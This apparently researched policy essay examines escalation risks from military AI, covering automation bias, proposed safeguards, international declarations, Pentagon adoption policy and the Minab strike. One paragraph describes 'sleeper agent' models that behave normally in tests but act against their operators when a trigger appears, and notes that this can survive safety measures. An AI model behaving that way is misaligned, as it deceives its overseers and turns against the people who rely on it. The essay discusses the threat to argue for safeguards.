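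Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer. But it poorly describes the officials who prepared the operation, because they trusted what looked like a colleague's work and learned only at the last moment that AI was involved. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, similarly observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report.

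The West Point experiment didn't test this situation, because its participants received the advice directly and could judge it for themselves. Even a well-trained officer can't adjust her trust in an algorithm if she doesn't know that one wrote the report she is reading. Training the analysts would help, and so would a label on the report stating which conclusions came from AI and what evidence supports them. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for checking AI-generated information.

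The main counterargument is that analysts made similar mistakes long before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. That is also a reason to be careful with the anonymous source's claim that the 2026 report almost started a war.

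Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of Rivera and colleagues' paper and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from or explain how uncertain it is. But she thinks AI makes the problem worse, because it is much easier for an officer to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. That seems right in the case of the ship. A careless analyst without a chatbot might have made the same mistake, but would have had to look for evidence of nuclear parts and write out the argument, and either task might have revealed that the evidence was missing.

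One incident can't show whether AI makes false intelligence more common. Investigators would need to compare the error rates of reports written with and without AI, and count the mistakes it helps analysts catch. This comparison is becoming more urgent because the Pentagon's January strategy aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Even if AI rarely misleads anyone, that many users could regularly produce false reports.

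## What the report recommended and what governments have done

Hoffman and Kim recommend six measures. Militaries would set requirements for the AI used in each mission, limit the questions it answers, and involve senior leaders in building and testing it. Internationally, the United States would disclose its safeguards, develop new ones with other states, and refrain from some operations that use or target AI. The worked examples below are invented, and some return to Northland and Southland.

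### Requirements for each mission

CSET's summary gives confidence metrics and safeguards against tampering or behaviour that nobody designed as examples of what a military might require. Confidence metrics estimate how likely a system's answer is to be correct. They address inadvertent escalation, because an officer who sees a low estimate has a reason to check the answer. Safeguards that detect tampering early would reduce the pressure towards deliberate escalation that Southland's leaders felt when they discovered the intruder.

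Requirements need to differ by mission because AI's reliability varies so much by task. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made things up on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models probably do better, but a tool good enough for summarising supply records may still be unsafe for identifying a ship's cargo.

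The main difficulty is how long testing takes. If a military required its warning software to raise a false alarm on no more than 1 in 1,000 quiet days, testers would need about eight years, or 3,000 quiet days, without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the software met the standard. Software that just missed the standard would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Simulations are faster, but they only cover crises that their designers imagined.

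Both kinds of safeguard can fail. Southland's software was wrong despite its 90% confidence. On tampering, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that this behaviour can persist despite standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it.

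In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) objects to any focus on the model's reliability and thinks militaries should look at how well people and software work together. That seems right but incomplete, because a military still needs to know how often the software is wrong. An article on The Republic of Agora (2025) found no sign that the Pentagon had department-wide metrics for this, although some programs had excellent ones.

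### Narrow questions for AI

Limiting AI to narrow questions addresses inadvertent escalation caused by using it on the wrong kind of problem. Software can estimate how soon a fleet could reach an island, because that depends mostly on distance and speed. It has much less evidence for judging whether the admiral has orders to land troops. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about people, for which militaries lack accurate models and direct observations.

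A military that refuses to use software to predict an enemy's decisions gives up the forecast its commanders most want. If such software ever became good at this, that military would be at a real disadvantage.

It is also hard to keep facts and judgments apart. If a system reports only facts but picks ten alarming ones out of a hundred for a commander's screen, she will probably conclude that the enemy is about to attack, even though nothing on the screen is about intent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that targeting software likewise shapes a decision before a person starts to consider it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes faith in a human reviewer as a false sense of security.

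General-purpose chatbots make the limit harder to enforce because an analyst can ask them anything. A military could block some questions or refuse to circulate the answers, but someone would have to check those questions and answers.

Hoffman and Kim also suggest considering a complete ban on AI in some areas. The Senate's version of this year's defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also prohibit using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those levels.

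### Senior leaders in development and testing

Hoffman and Kim recommend that senior decision-makers help develop and test the systems they will rely on, and learn enough about AI's flaws to recognise a failure. This is mainly meant to counter automation bias. A defence minister might take part in an exercise in which the organisers have secretly corrupted the warning software, and practise asking where its information comes from. The engineers would also learn from her responses, and might decide not to show her a percentage if she says she would order a mobilisation at 90%.

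Working with users can improve a system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The corps had operators and software engineers work together, and by 2022 a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

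Ministers and senior generals, though, have far less time for training than those operators. They also leave office, and their successors have to start again. Even a leader who stays may have outdated knowledge because the model has changed since the exercise. It is encouraging that the West Point cadets judged an algorithm's advice well, but nobody has shown that an occasional afternoon of training would enable a president to do the same.

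### Disclosing and sharing safeguards

If a state explains its safeguards before a crisis, its rivals have less reason to assume the worst when something goes wrong. Northland might announce, for example, that no AI program can attack a network without a named officer's approval, and that officers can shut down every such program. Southland might then be more willing to believe that a runaway program was an accident.

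A convincing assurance may also be useful to an attacker. If Southland reveals that its warning software ignores any radar signal that satellites don't confirm, Northland learns that it can hide an attack by blinding the satellites. Southland could say only that it has "robust safeguards", but Northland would learn nothing from that. A state can partly avoid this problem by disclosing its procedures, such as who approves an operation and how often testers examine a system, while keeping the technical details secret. It could also let a trusted third country examine the details, although few militaries would agree to that for their nuclear warning systems.

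Hoffman and Kim's proposal to develop safeguards with other states goes further, because it would make failures less likely on both sides. Without having to share their models, two rivals might agree on how to test software against faulty data, or how to record its recommendations so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

The objection to sharing testing methods with a rival is that better testing would also improve its weapons. According to CNAS (2023), China wants AI in its forces partly to gain an edge over the United States, and American officials may not want to help. Refusing makes sense if they expect a war and want Chinese software to fail in it, but much less sense if they hope to avoid one, since a false warning in Beijing could get Americans killed. Sharing is therefore easiest to defend for warning and command systems, where a Chinese mistake could harm the United States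 most. Technical cooperation would still not remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Restraint in operations that use or target AI

Hoffman and Kim call for restraint in offensive operations that use AI or target an opponent's AI, where the risk of escalation is significant. This could prevent both the accident that began with Northland's runaway program and the deliberate attack that followed its intrusion into Southland's route-planning software. But a military would have to give up attacks that might help it win, such as disrupting Chinese AI, which the FPRI article proposed.

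The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) gives some support to the concern behind this measure. It drew on interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise about AI in nuclear command. One risk it identified was that an attacker who corrupts an opponent's data could cause either paralysis or inadvertent escalation.

Verifying that a state is refraining from hacking would be extremely hard. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships at sea, each navy could see whether the other obeyed. Restraint in hacking cannot be observed this way. To prove it, a state would have to show inspectors its hacking tools and the networks it had entered, which would make the tools useless. Even a victim that discovers an intrusion may not know who was responsible. A state planning an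 attack would also be happy to promise restraint, so a promise alone should hardly reassure anyone.

A state could also break the promise without realising it. Northland's planners thought they were attacking a ship tracker, so they would have judged the risk of escalation low and gone ahead. A clearer rule would ban attacks on all nuclear warning and command systems, but Southland would then have to say which computers those systems run on, which would give Northland a list of targets. Running missile warning on separate machines would protect Southland even if Northland broke the promise.

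Restraint is worthwhile even without verification, because a state that avoids reckless operations will cause fewer accidents whether or not its rivals believe it is avoiding them. Horowitz similarly supports confidence-building measures, which the Cold War rivals used to avoid unintended war, but warns that they are "not a panacea".

### The Political Declaration and the nuclear statement

The United States was already seeking international commitments when Hoffman and Kim published their brief. A month earlier, on 16 February 2023, it had unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The Declaration is not legally binding. According to ExecutiveGov, the original version called for rigorous testing, monitoring and auditing, assessment by senior officials, and the ability to deactivate a system.

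A revised version followed in November 2023. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) lists its main provisions, including oversight, safeguards, staff training and clearly defined functions for each system. These resemble what Hoffman and Kim recommend for militaries, and the Declaration also promotes public commitments and international cooperation. It contains no promise not to attack another state's AI, the hardest of Hoffman and Kim's proposals to verify.

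The Declaration had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). By March 2024 it had 54. That month the State Department hosted a meeting of 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

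China did not endorse the Declaration, so it did little to encourage precautions in the country Hoffman and Kim most wanted to reach. Its present influence is unclear, even in Washington. It remains voluntary, and the Pentagon's priorities are now quite different from those of the officials who wrote it.

China made a narrower commitment. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to Hoffman and Kim's idea of ruling AI out of some areas, and neither side had to reveal anything about its systems. But the statement has no means of verification, and it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. A president who launched missiles because software wrongly reported an attack would still be meeting the commitment. The first version of the Political Declaration called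 for human involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out, but the United States dropped that provision from the November 2023 version.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

American policy in 2026 puts far more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. The Pentagon's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing, contracting or hiring requirement not set by statute. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to testing and evaluation, among others, as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

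Hegseth has a point that delay can be dangerous. Soldiers can die because useful software is stuck in an approval process. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't built up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it increased the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

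A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable. But Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigned no office or money to this work. Congress has gone somewhat further in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. That framework could eventually supply some of the requirements that Hoffman and Kim want.

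The 30-day rule is hard to reconcile with the report's advice. A month may be enough to test a model on office work, but it is not enough to learn how warning software behaves in a crisis or to familiarise senior leaders with it.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect two months before the brief. It includes guidelines to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures, but it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, such as a drone picking its own target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out decision support systems, such as software that recommends a target to an officer.

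They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement and an operator carefully reviews every AI-generated target at each stage. If twenty people each worked a 12-hour shift, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, roughly the number that Maven helped to generate in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. With 5,000 targets, a daily figure that Kane and Chaudhry also cite for Maven, they would have less than three minutes for each. The military could make careful review feasible by assigning more people to it, but that would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

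CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests another approach, treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't address the criticism from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who accept that a person makes the final decision but worry about how the software shapes it. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he wasn't very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require human judgment by law.

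### Maven after the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the admiral who heads US Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

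The fullest account of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises it. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but AI's exact role remains unresolved.

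If this account is right, limiting AI to narrow questions would not have been enough. "Is this building military?" is a narrow question, but software that relies on an outdated record will still get it wrong. A requirement to check the record against recent images might have saved the school.

The military has since adopted something similar. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a Yeshiva World article that also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Analysts also have more public information about civilian activity, and the military has strengthened its procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

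These changes are an improvement and match Hoffman and Kim's call for safeguards suited to the mission. But Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a warning only helps if someone acts on it and updates the record. Analysts may also come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike, an error of omission caused by automation bias. More than 100,000 people now use Maven, up from 20,000 in 2025 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so even a low error rate could produce many such mistakes.

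### CSET's later advice to commanders

Probasco, Toner and colleagues' April 2025 brief offers advice that a commander could follow without waiting for Washington. CSET's summary lists five steps:

- Decide when, where and in what context a unit may use the software.
- Train operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations.
- Recertify units regularly.
- Appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit.
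- Record the software's flaws and its users' mistakes.

Hoffman and Kim's recommendations are mainly for designers, senior leaders and governments, while this advice is mostly for the units that use the software. It includes no international measures, so it would not reassure China. It is more practical in other respects, because a commander can immediately forbid a tool's use in an unfamiliar region, whereas new design requirements may take years.

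Keeping records may be the most valuable of the five steps. Nobody can estimate how often a system misleads people unless users report the errors, including those they catch in time, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. The records would also help engineers set realistic requirements for the next system.

Regular certification is harder to combine with the Pentagon's 30-day rule. If certifying a unit takes two weeks and a new model arrives every month, the unit will spend about half its time using a model it isn't certified to use. A commander could keep the old model until the certification is finished, but that would go against a policy that treats such delays as a risk.
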